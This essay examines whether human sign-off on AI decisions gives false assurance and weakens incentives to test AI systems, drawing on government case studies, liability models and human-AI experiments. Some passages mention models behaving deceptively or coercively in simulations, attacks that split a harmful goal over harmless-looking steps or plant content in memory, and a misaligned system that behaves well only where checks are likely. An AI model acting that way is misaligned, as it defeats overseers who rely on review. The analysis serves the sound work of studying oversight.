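# Nominal human sign-off on AI decisions: false assurance and the incentive to verify alignment

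## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Human sign-off means that a computer system proposes a decision and a person approves it before it takes effect. Public agencies use it in immigration and benefits cases, employers in hiring, and hospitals in diagnosis. It is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase that covers any arrangement in which a person takes part in an automated decision, regardless of what that person can do. Defenders regard sign-off as a safeguard against machine error. Critics reply that it often protects little but reassures people who might otherwise insist on testing the system, so AI systems get less scrutiny than they would if no human were involved.

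The British Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It sorts the records of people subject to immigration control and recommends which case an official should take up next, and for what action. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. In response to a freedom of information request about how it tests the tool, the ministry said, "The final decision always rests with the caseworker." The exchange appears in *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO accepted the ministry's account that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but it was ruling on which documents the ministry could withhold and did not audit the tool.

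Suppose a caseworker gets through 300 recommendations in a seven-hour day (the number is invented). That leaves 84 seconds for each. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, so the quickest way through the queue is to accept. Booth (2024), in *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say*, reported campaigners' fear that officials would rubber-stamp life-changing decisions. The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for acceptances, that it encourages staff to reject poor recommendations, that staff must enter an accepted action in a separate system before it takes effect, and that it checks its data and rules every year on a random sample. To judge how good the review is, one would also need to know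 how many recommendations were wrong, and how many of the wrong ones caseworkers rejected.

### Three links, and what would break them

The critics' argument, which Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, made in full for public agencies, is a chain:

1. *Weak protection*: the person's approval prevents little of the harm that the system would do alone.
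2. *Reassurance*: the approval makes regulators, firms or the public more confident in the system.
3. *Less verification*: people who feel reassured demand or fund less verification, meaning work that produces evidence about whether a system is reliable and aligned, such as testing, auditing and study of its internals.

The claim that review offers weak protection can be tested by running the same system on the same cases with and without its reviewer. If harm is substantially lower with the reviewer, this step of the argument fails, and the review counts as effective human oversight. In nominal human involvement, by contrast, a person formally approves or reviews a decision but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change it for the better.

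The natural number to ask for is the catch rate, the share of a system's errors of a given kind that a reviewer finds and corrects. It is not quite enough, because reviewers also overturn outputs that were right. Take DocBot, the imaginary hospital tool in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, which diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly while doctors on their own manage 80 percent. Among 1,000 patients DocBot makes 100 errors. A doctor who wrongly overturns 5 percent of the 900 correct diagnoses adds 45 errors, and so has to catch 45 of the original 100 just to break even. (Errors differ in gravity, of course. A reviewer who catches little except the rare fatal mistake may still be well worth having.)

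The claim about reassurance would be wrong if people trusted a system no more with a reviewer than without one, or if their trust rose only where the review worked. Patients who prefer the hospital where doctors check DocBot's plans are right to do so if the checking improves the plans. False assurance is confidence in a safeguard that exceeds the protection it gives. Some regulators already decline to be reassured by human review. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes rules that Colorado adopted in November 2026, under which the state presumes that an AI score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed the score before or while deciding. An employer who disputes this has to produce evidence about what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had authority to disagree with the score.

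Less verification is the hardest link to test because it concerns work that nobody did. It could be tested by comparing similar systems with and without sign-off, or one organisation before and after it added a reviewer. Equal or heavier testing where humans sign off would count against the link, and the Home Office's yearly sampling is a small piece of such evidence. Cases where evidence is missing are easier to find but harder to interpret. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, found that the UK's Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the lists of people barred from such work, gives its caseworkers AI-written summaries in about 1,200 cases a month and has published no accuracy figure for them. That fits the critics' account, but the service might also have published nothing if no caseworkers had been involved.

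Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). He would let AI agents run unattended only with minimal privileges, a strong risk management framework, prior analysis of the networks and continuous monitoring. His position points more directly to the substitution that critics have in mind, because he gives up on the human reviewer and asks for other safeguards instead. He is only one official speaking at a conference, and the safeguards he asks for are mostly network security, but one would expect to see this pattern more often if the link holds.

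### Why reviewers and their employers might take less care

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It bears on weak protection because it affects the reviewer, and Green cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. But it is not inevitable. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores, attended to very high and very low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the algorithm. When they disagreed with it, they said it overemphasized historical data and did not account for context. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports a congresswoman's statement that some employees of the US veterans' agency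 had also seen incorrect information from their claims tools. Neither source gives a catch rate, and caseworkers who avoid automation bias by ignoring a score will also ignore it when it is right.

Two other mechanisms affect the people who pay for testing. Risk compensation means taking less care because one feels protected, regardless of who bears the consequences. An example would be an agency head who trims the testing budget because she believes clerks will catch the errors, even though her own agency will answer for the ones they miss. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the consequences. An example would be a vendor that tests less because the clerk who approves a bad decision will be blamed for it.

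The difference matters for remedies. Publishing a very low catch rate should alarm the agency head, whose mistake was a false belief. But the vendor may have known all along that the clerk catches very little, and relied only on courts or customers to hold the clerk responsible. In that case reassurance still plays a role, but it is the courts or customers who feel reassured while the vendor skimps on testing.

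### Why approved outputs say little about alignment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers and users intend, including in cases nobody checks. Case-by-case approval is a poor test of alignment because a reviewer judges only whether the output under review is acceptable.

A clean approval record can establish little about how often an AI system fails. Suppose a clerk approves 300 outputs in a day and finds no fault. If the cases were a random sample and the clerk would have recognised every failure, one could be 95 percent confident that the system fails in fewer than about 1 percent of such cases (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of cases). If the clerk recognises only one failure in ten, the same record is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent. The record sets no limit on the failure rate in cases unlike those 300.

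Each of those assumptions is shaky in practice. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece that draws together other people's research, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the failures that matter most in deployed systems tend to look enough like ordinary work that users and organisations get used to them. They add that good behaviour under one oversight regime may not carry over to another with different tools, incentives or monitoring. In controlled simulations, advanced models under pressure have behaved deceptively or coercively, though Kasneci and Kasneci note that this does not establish how often deployed models do so. Risk can also build up over a sequence of steps. An attacker may spread a harmful goal over many harmless-looking requests, or plant misleading content that the system stores and later treats as established knowledge. A person who approves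 each step separately could approve every one correctly, given the information available to her, and still let the attack through.

Some files never reach the reviewer. Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, gives the example of an AI intake assistant at a New Zealand law firm. A caller was dismissed from his job 80 days ago and has a 90-day limit for raising a grievance. The assistant classes him as "not a fit", no lawyer sees the enquiry, and the deadline passes. A lawyer could carefully review every accepted client and never learn of it. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a page from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes a system in which the unreviewed eligibility decisions favour the applicant. A tool that uses some machine-learned rules approves the eligibility of routine applicants for visitor records and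 passes all others to officers. It refuses nobody, and an officer runs the security checks and makes the final decision. But no officer reviews the eligibility of the applicants the tool approves, including any it wrongly finds eligible.

Individual reviews can still contribute to verification. If an agency records every override, compares the overrides with later outcomes and audits a random sample of what the system screened out, it learns about the system as well as the individual cases. Strydom recommends such an audit, weighted towards rejections. Signing off on each file does not include this work, so someone has to do it separately.

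### Apparent and actual human involvement

Legal scholarship has terms for humans who appear to make decisions but do not. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human has meaningful influence over particular cases from whether a human appears to, two questions that most earlier writing had treated as one. Combining the yes-or-no answers to these questions gives four kinds of system.

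| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity: a traditional court | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk with no power to make exceptions |
| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation: a delivery robot that remote workers steer | Full automation: a lottery |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives from an older object after losing its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. In skeuomorphic humanity, the leftover feature is a person. The paper's example is a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who turns a driver away because his insurance card is on his phone instead of on paper. Because the clerk is human, the driver thinks a good argument might persuade her, but she has no authority to override the rule.

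This is their reason why a merely apparent human misleads. People infer from the presence of a person that someone can hear an objection and reverse the outcome, and they relax accordingly; when they need the appeal, it isn't there. A second harm falls on the public as a whole. Voters who believe that officials are making a class of decisions will not ask whether they want a machine to make them. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues do allow that the appearance of a human can be worth keeping, for instance to soften the delivery of grave medical news. (They also call any gap between appearance and reality "misalignment", which has nothing to do with alignment in the sense used for AI goals.)

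Most sign-off doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the reviewer usually exists and can usually say no. One example is a planned change to Australia's disability insurance scheme, the NDIS. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported from a staff briefing that a computer program, not described as AI, would generate each participant's budget. A staff member would then sign it off as "quality assurer". She could not alter the budget, only accept the assessment behind it or order a new one. A spokesperson said, "It is not an automated system," since trained assessors would conduct the assessments. The planning rules were still among the topics for public consultation in 2026, according to the Australian Government Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub*. Under that design, humans have some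 influence over what goes into the program but none over how it calculates the budget. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note in a footnote that involvement comes in degrees, and that people may correctly notice a human but misjudge her role. False assurance here would usually consist of that misjudgement more than of outright pretence. Their argument is conceptual, however, and they do not measure how many people make the mistake or what those people do as a result.

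### How strong a claim

People who call human sign-off a sham may mean quite different things.

The simplest version of the claim is that sign-off is useless because outcomes would be the same without it. This is the extreme case of weak protection. It requires no other premise, so it would hold even if nobody felt reassured.

A more moderate version is that sign-off is useful but oversold, because reviewers catch some errors but fewer than regulators or customers suppose. Supporting this requires measuring how much protection sign-off gives and showing that people's confidence in it is higher. This version can be true even when there is plenty of testing. Overselling can be an honest mistake or a sales technique, such as humanwashing, which is the use of a human in the loop to make a product look safer than it is.

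The strongest version of the claim is that sign-off makes things worse on balance, and it is the only version that needs all three links. (A reviewer who spoils more good outputs than he repairs bad ones also makes things worse, but directly, without changing anyone's incentive to test.) The three links are not sufficient, because the lost verification must also have been able to remove a larger share of the errors than the reviewer does. Suppose a system would make 100 harmful errors, and a reviewer catches 10 and spoils nothing. If the agency would have paid for testing that removed 30 errors without the reviewer, sign-off leaves the public with 90 errors instead of 70. If the testing would have removed only 5, sign-off leaves 90 instead of 95, which is an improvement despite the false assurance. The condition is easier to meet when the reviewer catches 10 percent of errors than when he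 catches 60 percent.

The answer also depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. An agency that could not point to a human might test its system more thoroughly, deploy it with no check, or not deploy it. People are more willing to accept AI when a human takes part, according to In-Mind, so sign-off may decide whether an agency adopts a tool. If the agency would not have deployed the system without sign-off, the system's errors should be compared with those of the officials who did the job before.

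## Economic models of who invests in reliability when a human signs off

Whether sign-off makes things worse on balance depends on how many extra errors it leads developers and buyers to leave in the system, and on how many the reviewer catches. Let e₀ be the system's error rate when it runs without sign-off, e₁ its error rate when it runs with sign-off (counted before the reviewer looks), and c the reviewer's catch rate. The public then faces an error rate of e₀ without sign-off and e₁(1 − c) with it. Sign-off raises harm when

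e₁ / e₀ > 1 / (1 − c)

When c is 10 percent, the right-hand side is 1.11, so an 11 percent rise in the AI's errors cancels the benefit of having a reviewer. When c is 60 percent, it is 2.5, and errors would have to rise by 150 percent to cancel the benefit. A developer could plausibly raise the AI's error rate by 11 percent by skipping a round of testing, but a 150 percent rise would take serious neglect.

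This arithmetic overstates the reviewer's benefit because it leaves out the correct outputs he overturns. Suppose the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors but also overturns 5 percent of the correct outputs. The final error rate is then 8.5 percent instead of 4 percent, and a rise of about 43 percent in the AI's errors, instead of 150 percent, is enough to make sign-off a net loss.

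The catch rate also has to account for how much damage each kind of error does. In a hypothetical set of 100 errors, 90 are slips, such as a wrong date or a misread form, and 10 come from the system steadily pursuing the wrong goal while its outputs look like ordinary work. The reviewer catches 60 percent of the slips and none of the others. His overall catch rate is 54 percent, which suggests that errors could more than double before sign-off did net harm. But if each of the 10 does 50 times the damage of a slip, he prevents only 9 percent of the damage, and a 10 percent rise in both kinds of error cancels out the damage he prevents. For the misaligned outputs alone, c is zero, so any rise in them is a net loss. Measuring c requires errors with a known right answer, and slips are far easier to supply than misaligned outputs, so a published catch rate may well be the wrong number to use in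 the formula.

The remaining ratio, e₁/e₀, depends on how developers and buyers respond to the presence of a reviewer. Measuring it directly would require the same system to be built twice, once by people who expected a reviewer and once by people who did not. Economists have instead modelled the response, and their models seem at first to disagree.

### A developer whose care nobody can see

A standard principle in the economics of accident law is that liability should fall on whoever can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost, because a party that faces no liability will take too little care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle to AI systems assembled from many suppliers' parts and argues that current law allocates liability poorly. Liability falls on the human supervisor who approves the last step rather than on the designer of the faulty memory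 or retrieval component that caused the error.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, work out what different allocations would do to reliability. Their model has two players, a developer who sells an AI system and a user, such as a doctor or an architect, who decides whether to act on its advice. It runs as follows:

1. The developer starts from a baseline reliability p₀, which everyone knows and which comes free from outside research. It can pay to raise reliability to some higher level p, for instance with better data or more testing. Nobody else sees whether it does. It then sets a price.
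2. If the user buys the system, it advises for or against a risky activity, such as an operation. With probability p the system is reliable and the advice is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and the advice is no better than a coin toss.
3. The user can check the advice at a cost k. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm, so m is the catch rate of a user who bothers to check.
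4. The user goes ahead or holds back. If he goes ahead and circumstances turn out to be bad, third parties suffer harm. He also suffers a loss of reputation, which no liability rule can shift to anyone else.

The law can make the user pay for the harm (operator liability) or make the developer pay when the user followed its system's advice (developer liability). It can also make the user pay unless they checked the advice, in which case the developer pays (conditional liability). Actual legal rules are more complicated than any of these.

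Under operator liability, the developer invests nothing beyond the baseline. The user cannot see how reliable the system is, so the price he will pay depends on how reliable he expects it to be. An extra month of testing therefore costs the developer money without raising the price, and it saves the developer no damages because the user pays those. The user anticipates this, so he expects baseline reliability and pays for no more.

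The user knows that the developer has cut corners, and the developer is aware that the user knows. Verification therefore disappears without the false reassurance that the critics' argument requires. The cause is moral hazard, which arises only when someone else bears the cost and nobody can observe the developer's care. De Chiara and colleagues show this by assuming instead that reliability is public. Operator liability then leads to the efficient level of investment, because the developer can charge for every improvement.

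Sign-off could therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to invest, depending on how it affects the buyer's information. If a hospital sees only finished decisions, it will miss most of the AI's mistakes because a diligent reviewer will have corrected them. If it also has a log of those corrections and an audit of the decisions the reviewer left unchanged, it can refuse to pay for a bad system. A developer can also give itself a reason to invest by voluntarily taking on liability, and buyers who understand this will be more willing to adopt the product. De Chiara and colleagues mention Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers against copyright suits over its AI's output.

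The user also behaves rationally, and the result can look a lot like automation bias. In De Chiara and colleagues' numerical illustration, a user under operator liability checks favourable advice only when p is between about 14 and 89 percent. Below that range, he doesn't act on the advice. Above it, the advice is right about 95 percent of the time, and he acts on it without checking, even though he would have to pay for all the harm. Under developer liability, the same user never checks.

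### Why better reviewers can mean worse AI

Developer liability restores the incentive to invest in reliability because the developer now pays for the hallucinations that users miss. If users catch a share m of hallucinations, the developer's gain from each extra point of reliability is multiplied by 1 − m. When users catch 80 percent, for example, an improvement saves the developer a fifth of what it would save if users didn't check.

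Better human supervision can thus lower the AI's accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues show that accuracy can even fall below the efficient level, because the developer ignores the user's losses from lower accuracy. This result holds only under developer liability, because under operator liability accuracy is already at the baseline and cannot fall further.

If the developer stays liable, a good reviewer greatly weakens its incentive to invest in reliability and a nominal reviewer hardly does, which is awkward for the critics. A nominal reviewer does serious damage only if his approval changes who pays. With the paper's illustrative values, including a baseline reliability of 50 percent, a fully liable developer with no reviewer would raise reliability to about 63 percent. The other rows below follow from the same cost function, assuming the reviewer checks everything. Expected harm is proportional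 to the last column.

| Arrangement | Hallucinations per 100 recommendations | Left after review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reviewer, developer liable | 37 | 37 |
| Reviewer catches 10%, developer liable | 38 | 34 |
| Reviewer catches 10%, reviewer liable | 50 | 45 |
| Reviewer catches 80%, developer liable | 47 | 9 |
| Reviewer catches 80%, reviewer liable | 50 | 10 |

Sign-off does net harm in only one of these cases, where a weak reviewer takes over the liability. The AI's errors then rise by 36 percent, well past the 11 percent that a catch rate of 10 percent can absorb. A strong reviewer who takes over the liability still cuts harm by almost three-quarters. (The table flatters weak reviewers. At these values, a user who could find only 10 percent of hallucinations would not think checking worth the cost, and all 50 would get through.)

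The first row assumes that the developer would be liable if there were no reviewer. De Chiara and colleagues also consider the case where nobody is liable, in which the developer invests as little as it does under operator liability. The first row would then be 50, and adding even a weak reviewer could only help. So the claim that sign-off erodes the incentive to build reliable AI depends on who would have been liable for any harm without it.

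Conditional liability comes closest to what people usually mean by a rubber stamp, because checking itself can shift liability away from the user. De Chiara and colleagues find that some users will check purely for this reason, when they intend to go ahead regardless. A check is more attractive as legal cover when it detects fewer hallucinations. For example, a recommendation might have a 1.2 percent chance of ending in harm of 20, for an expected liability of 0.24, and a check might cost 0.2. A user who checks is liable only if the check finds a hallucination. A check that finds 10 percent of hallucinations therefore removes 90 percent of the expected liability, or about 0.22, and is worth buying. A check that finds 80 percent removes only about 0.05, so the user skips it.

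If a court can verify that the user checked but not what he found, and he has little reputation at stake, he may check, discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway. If baseline reliability is high enough that users don't check, the developer owes nothing and again invests nothing.

De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the user liable can give a better overall result than holding the developer liable when baseline reliability is intermediate, because checking is then worthwhile and only a liable user will do it. Once the baseline is high enough, developer liability always does better, because only that rule still leads to any investment. The revised version of the paper, from March 2026, keeps these results. If they are right, a rule that makes the person who signs off responsible for the outcome may suit a mediocre AI system but become a mistake as the system improves.

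### When the buyer can judge accuracy

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model too, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an AI system and sells it to a user, whose decision may harm third parties. The AI predicts the state of the world, such as whether a patient has cancer. The user puts effort into a separate question, such as whether this patient would benefit from aggressive treatment. A policymaker divides liability between the user and the manufacturer. If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, the best division puts all of the liability on the user.

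Suppose an improvement to the system cuts the user's expected damages by £1,000. The system is now worth £1,000 more to her, and the manufacturer, which has no competitors, raises the price by that amount. Through the price, the manufacturer therefore bears the full cost of its errors, even though the law makes the user fully liable. Her liability also leads her to put the right amount of effort into her own judgment.

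De Chiara and colleagues also have a single seller who can charge the user everything the system is worth to him, so market power doesn't explain the disagreement. The models differ in whether the price can respond to the accuracy the developer actually chose. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model it can, because the user observes accuracy, at least roughly. In the main version of De Chiara and colleagues' model, the price responds only to the accuracy the user expects. When they make accuracy public, they get the same answer as Obidzinski and Oytana. A hospital that can test a diagnostic tool on a thousand of its own past cases before buying is close to the market in Obidzinski and Oytana's model, where user liability works. A hospital that subscribes to a general-purpose model, with no test results for its own patients, is closer to the market in De Chiara and colleagues' main model, where user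 liability fails.

Obidzinski and Oytana then model automation bias by letting the user overestimate the AI's accuracy. She puts in too little effort because she thinks errors are rarer than they are. The effect on the manufacturer depends on how her belief changes when the AI's actual accuracy changes. If she believes a tool is right 95 percent of the time, whether the true figure is 80 or 90, she will pay nothing for the improvement from 80 to 90. The manufacturer then has no reason to make it, which is nearly the same result as when investment is unobservable. If her estimate rises faster than the true accuracy, the manufacturer invests too much, because she pays for a larger improvement than the one it made.

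Moving some liability to the manufacturer is the obvious remedy and can help, but Obidzinski and Oytana can't say in general that it will raise accuracy where accuracy is too low. The manufacturer would gain from making fewer errors, but a more accurate AI also leads the user to put in less effort, and the manufacturer would now share liability for her lapses. Overestimating accuracy by a given amount matters most, relative to the errors that remain, when the AI is very accurate. A user who thinks a 98 percent accurate AI is 99 percent accurate underestimates its error rate by half, whereas one who mistakes 80 percent for 81 underestimates it by a twentieth. A monopolist won't correct users who overestimate its product, though a competitor might.

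The mistaken belief in this model is about the AI. Critics of sign-off worry instead that customers, regulators or courts overestimate how many errors the reviewer catches. Neither paper models that belief, but the same reasoning extends to it. Customers who think that reviewers catch 90 percent of errors will value an improvement in the AI at a tenth of what it would be worth without review. If reviewers catch only 10 percent, the improvement is actually worth nine-tenths of that unreviewed value. Customers then pay the developer for only one-ninth of the harm the improvement prevents. This would be false assurance in the strict sense, and it would reduce investment even if customers knew exactly how accurate the AI was on its own.

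### Safety duties on the firm downstream

The party relying on someone else's checking may be the developer of the underlying model, which reaches users through another company's product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general-purpose developer whose model specialists adapt for uses such as healthcare, law or finance. The developer's investment sets a starting level of safety, which each specialist can raise at its own expense. The firms share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. A regulator can require the developer, the specialist or both to meet a minimum level.

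Laufer and colleagues find that, surprisingly, a weak minimum imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than no regulation would. In their example, safety reaches 0.5 without any rules. If a rule requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the developer knows the specialist must reach that level regardless, so it contributes nothing and safety falls to 0.49.

That drop is tiny, but a lower minimum can cause a larger one. If the firms split revenue equally, the same equations give each of them a profit of about 0.19 without rules. Under the 0.49 minimum, the developer's profit rises to about 0.25 and the specialist's falls almost to zero. The developer would make the same switch at any minimum above 0.375, so a rule set at 0.38 cuts safety by nearly a quarter. Minimums above the unregulated level never backfire, and neither do rules that apply only to the developer.

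Stronger rules on both firms can leave everyone better off. In the same example, a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product doubles safety and raises each firm's profit from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both firms would have liked to strike this deal privately but couldn't, because once the developer has made its larger investment, the specialist does better by investing less. A legal minimum is a commitment device that lets each firm invest without fear that the other will cut back and rely on its effort.

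This applies to human sign-off only by analogy, since the model has no reviewer. A law that requires a hospital to have doctors approve an AI's output resembles a duty on the downstream firm, and a developer might well leave errors for the doctors to find. But the specialist in the model meets the minimum because it would otherwise be penalized, while a rule that only requires a person to approve sets no minimum catch rate. Safety could therefore fall further than in the model, with nobody obliged to make up the difference.

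The analogy also has a weakness that favours developers. In the model, coasting is profitable because the specialist makes up the shortfall and the shared revenue survives. If a nominal reviewer makes up none of it and customers can tell, a developer that cuts safety loses revenue and has no reason to do it. The developer gains only if customers or courts credit the reviewer with work he isn't doing. The incentive to cut safety therefore depends on reassurance here, which it does not in the hidden-investment model.

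The backfiring result also depends on the model of the market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds several downstream firms that compete and bargain with the model provider over access fees. More safety training makes accidents rarer, at a rate Tsoy takes from machine-learning scaling laws. In this version, minimum safety rules raise investment whether they apply upstream or downstream, and they do not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' stylised costs and their model's lack of direct competition and bargaining.

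Even without liability or reputational loss, Tsoy's provider has some reason to invest, because a safer model is worth more to the firms that pay for access. They see its investment before they negotiate, so this is again a market with observable reliability. The provider may still invest too little, since it doesn't collect the full value of the safety it creates. Competition, however, generally leads the downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Strict rules can cut profits enough to slow adoption or drive the provider out. Tsoy restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Together, the two papers make it hard to claim that a duty on the deployer generally reduces safety upstream, though it can under certain conditions, which someone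 would have to check.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

So far the catch rate has been fixed once the reviewer chooses to check. In practice an employer has to motivate reviewers to pay attention, which becomes harder as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, careful review almost never finds one, so an employee who is paid for results does nearly as well by approving everything. The firm therefore has to pay him more to stay alert as errors become rarer.

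*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models an employer who cannot see how hard a reviewer works and pays him according to how many of his final answers are correct. Extra effort changes an answer only when the AI was wrong, so the reward for effort is proportional to the AI's error rate, e. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the expected payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/e as e falls. Other schemes, such as bonuses for crossing an accuracy threshold, may slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as e approaches zero.

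The following figures are for a simple case that Yin and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper. The catch rate equals effort, and the cost of effort is half its square. Pay is per correct answer, in arbitrary units.

| AI error rate | Catch rate if pay stays at 6 | Errors that survive review | Pay needed for a 60% catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 90% | 1.5% | 4 |
| 10% | 60% | 4.0% | 6 |
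| 1% | 6% | 0.9% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 600 |

Between the first row and the second, the AI improves but the final result gets worse, because the reviewer's drop in attention outweighs the AI's improvement. This explains why a rational firm might prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, which is one of the options Wharton lists. The others are to limit or delay adoption, or to rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. Further down the table, where the AI errs in 1 percent of cases, the reviewer is nearly useless, but fewer errors get through than before.

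In the break-even rule, c therefore tends to fall as the AI improves unless pay rises to match. A reviewer who could once offset a 150 percent rise in errors may later offset only a 6 percent rise. If a firm hired reviewers for an early version of a system and still cites them as a safeguard three versions later, most of that protection may be gone. Wharton warns of an "illusion of control" when organisations require a human in the loop without rethinking pay and accountability.

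As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant wrong AI outputs in a small share of tasks and pay the reviewer a bonus for catching them. The reviewer can't tell which tasks these are, so he has to stay alert on all of them, and his incentive depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them. In the simple case above, planting errors in 5 percent of tasks with a bonus of 12 for each one caught sustains a 60 percent catch rate at an expected cost of 0.36 per task, however good the AI becomes. With ordinary accuracy pay and an AI error rate of 1 percent, the same catch rate costs about 60 per task.

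The method needs planted errors that resemble the AI's real ones, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. An employer can plant realistic slips, but can't plant a misaligned output without knowing what one would look like. Reviewers would therefore learn to find the planted kinds of error and might still miss others.

Some ways to improve human review cost less than bonuses. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues that making inspection faster or easier will improve results. He also values people who know which tasks an AI handles badly and can step in on those tasks. In De Chiara and colleagues' terms, easier inspection lowers k, and knowing the AI's weak spots lets the user incur k where inspection is most likely to find a problem. Neither helps much with failures that nobody expects.

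### What the models leave out

These are all models of incentives, and none gives a value of e₁/e₀ for any actual system. They can show that a response is possible and which conditions it depends on. The figures in the two tables are based on illustrative parameters and would change greatly with different ones.

Alignment fits these models badly. De Chiara and colleagues treat a hallucination as a random event with a fixed probability that the developer knows. A developer may not know whether its system is aligned, and finding out may take most of the work. A misaligned system might also behave well in exactly the cases where someone is likely to check, so m would be uninformative about the cases that matter. A developer facing liability would still have some reason to investigate, but only if it expected a court to trace the harm to its system.

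Another gap is that De Chiara and colleagues, like Obidzinski and Oytana, assume that whoever is liable can pay in full. A hospital may be able to, but a clerk who approves 300 files a day cannot. If the law or her employer treats her as the responsible party, then in practice nobody pays. This resembles the case without liability, in which the developer doesn't invest and the user checks only to protect his reputation. De Chiara and colleagues say that when one side cannot pay, the best allocation of liability changes, and regulation that applies before any harm occurs may be needed.

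If these models are roughly right, human sign-off should reduce testing most where it shifts liability away from the developer and buyers cannot measure the AI's accuracy themselves. Where buyers run their own trials before purchase, adding a reviewer should affect the developer's effort much less, unless the buyers also overrate the reviewer.

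## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The economic models take the catch rate as given. Experimenters can measure it by showing people incorrect AI outputs and counting how many they correct. Much of the research, however, measures whether a person and an AI together get more answers right than the AI alone, and a reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In-Mind's imaginary DocBot is right for 90 percent of patients, while doctors are right for 80 percent. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the doctor's mistakes are independent of DocBot's, the two will disagree about 260 of 1,000 patients. The doctor will be right about 80 of those and DocBot about 180. A doctor who always follows his own judgement therefore catches 80 percent of DocBot's errors but doubles the total number of errors, from 100 to 200. A doctor who always defers to DocBot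 catches none of its errors, but his patients get more correct diagnoses.

The deferential doctor is more accurate on average. The independent doctor could still be the better safeguard if DocBot's errors were mostly missed cancers and his own were mostly unnecessary scans. Studies that count every error equally can't show which doctor is the better safeguard.

### Accuracy of people and AI together

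The usual baseline is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

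The losses came from decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the combination did better by 0.19, but that estimate is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Sign-off is a decision task because the reviewer approves or rejects the AI's output, so the decision-task figure is the relevant one.

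The effect of combining people with AI depends heavily on which is better at the task alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 relative to the AI. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating the people by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate and the combination 69 percent. In classifying birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate and the combination 90 percent.

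The bird result implies a good catch rate, because people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63 percent, to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 percent. We can infer almost nothing about the catch rate from the hotel result. People might have caught none of the AI's errors and wrongly changed about 5 percent of its correct answers, or caught half of the errors and wrongly changed about 24 percent of the correct answers.

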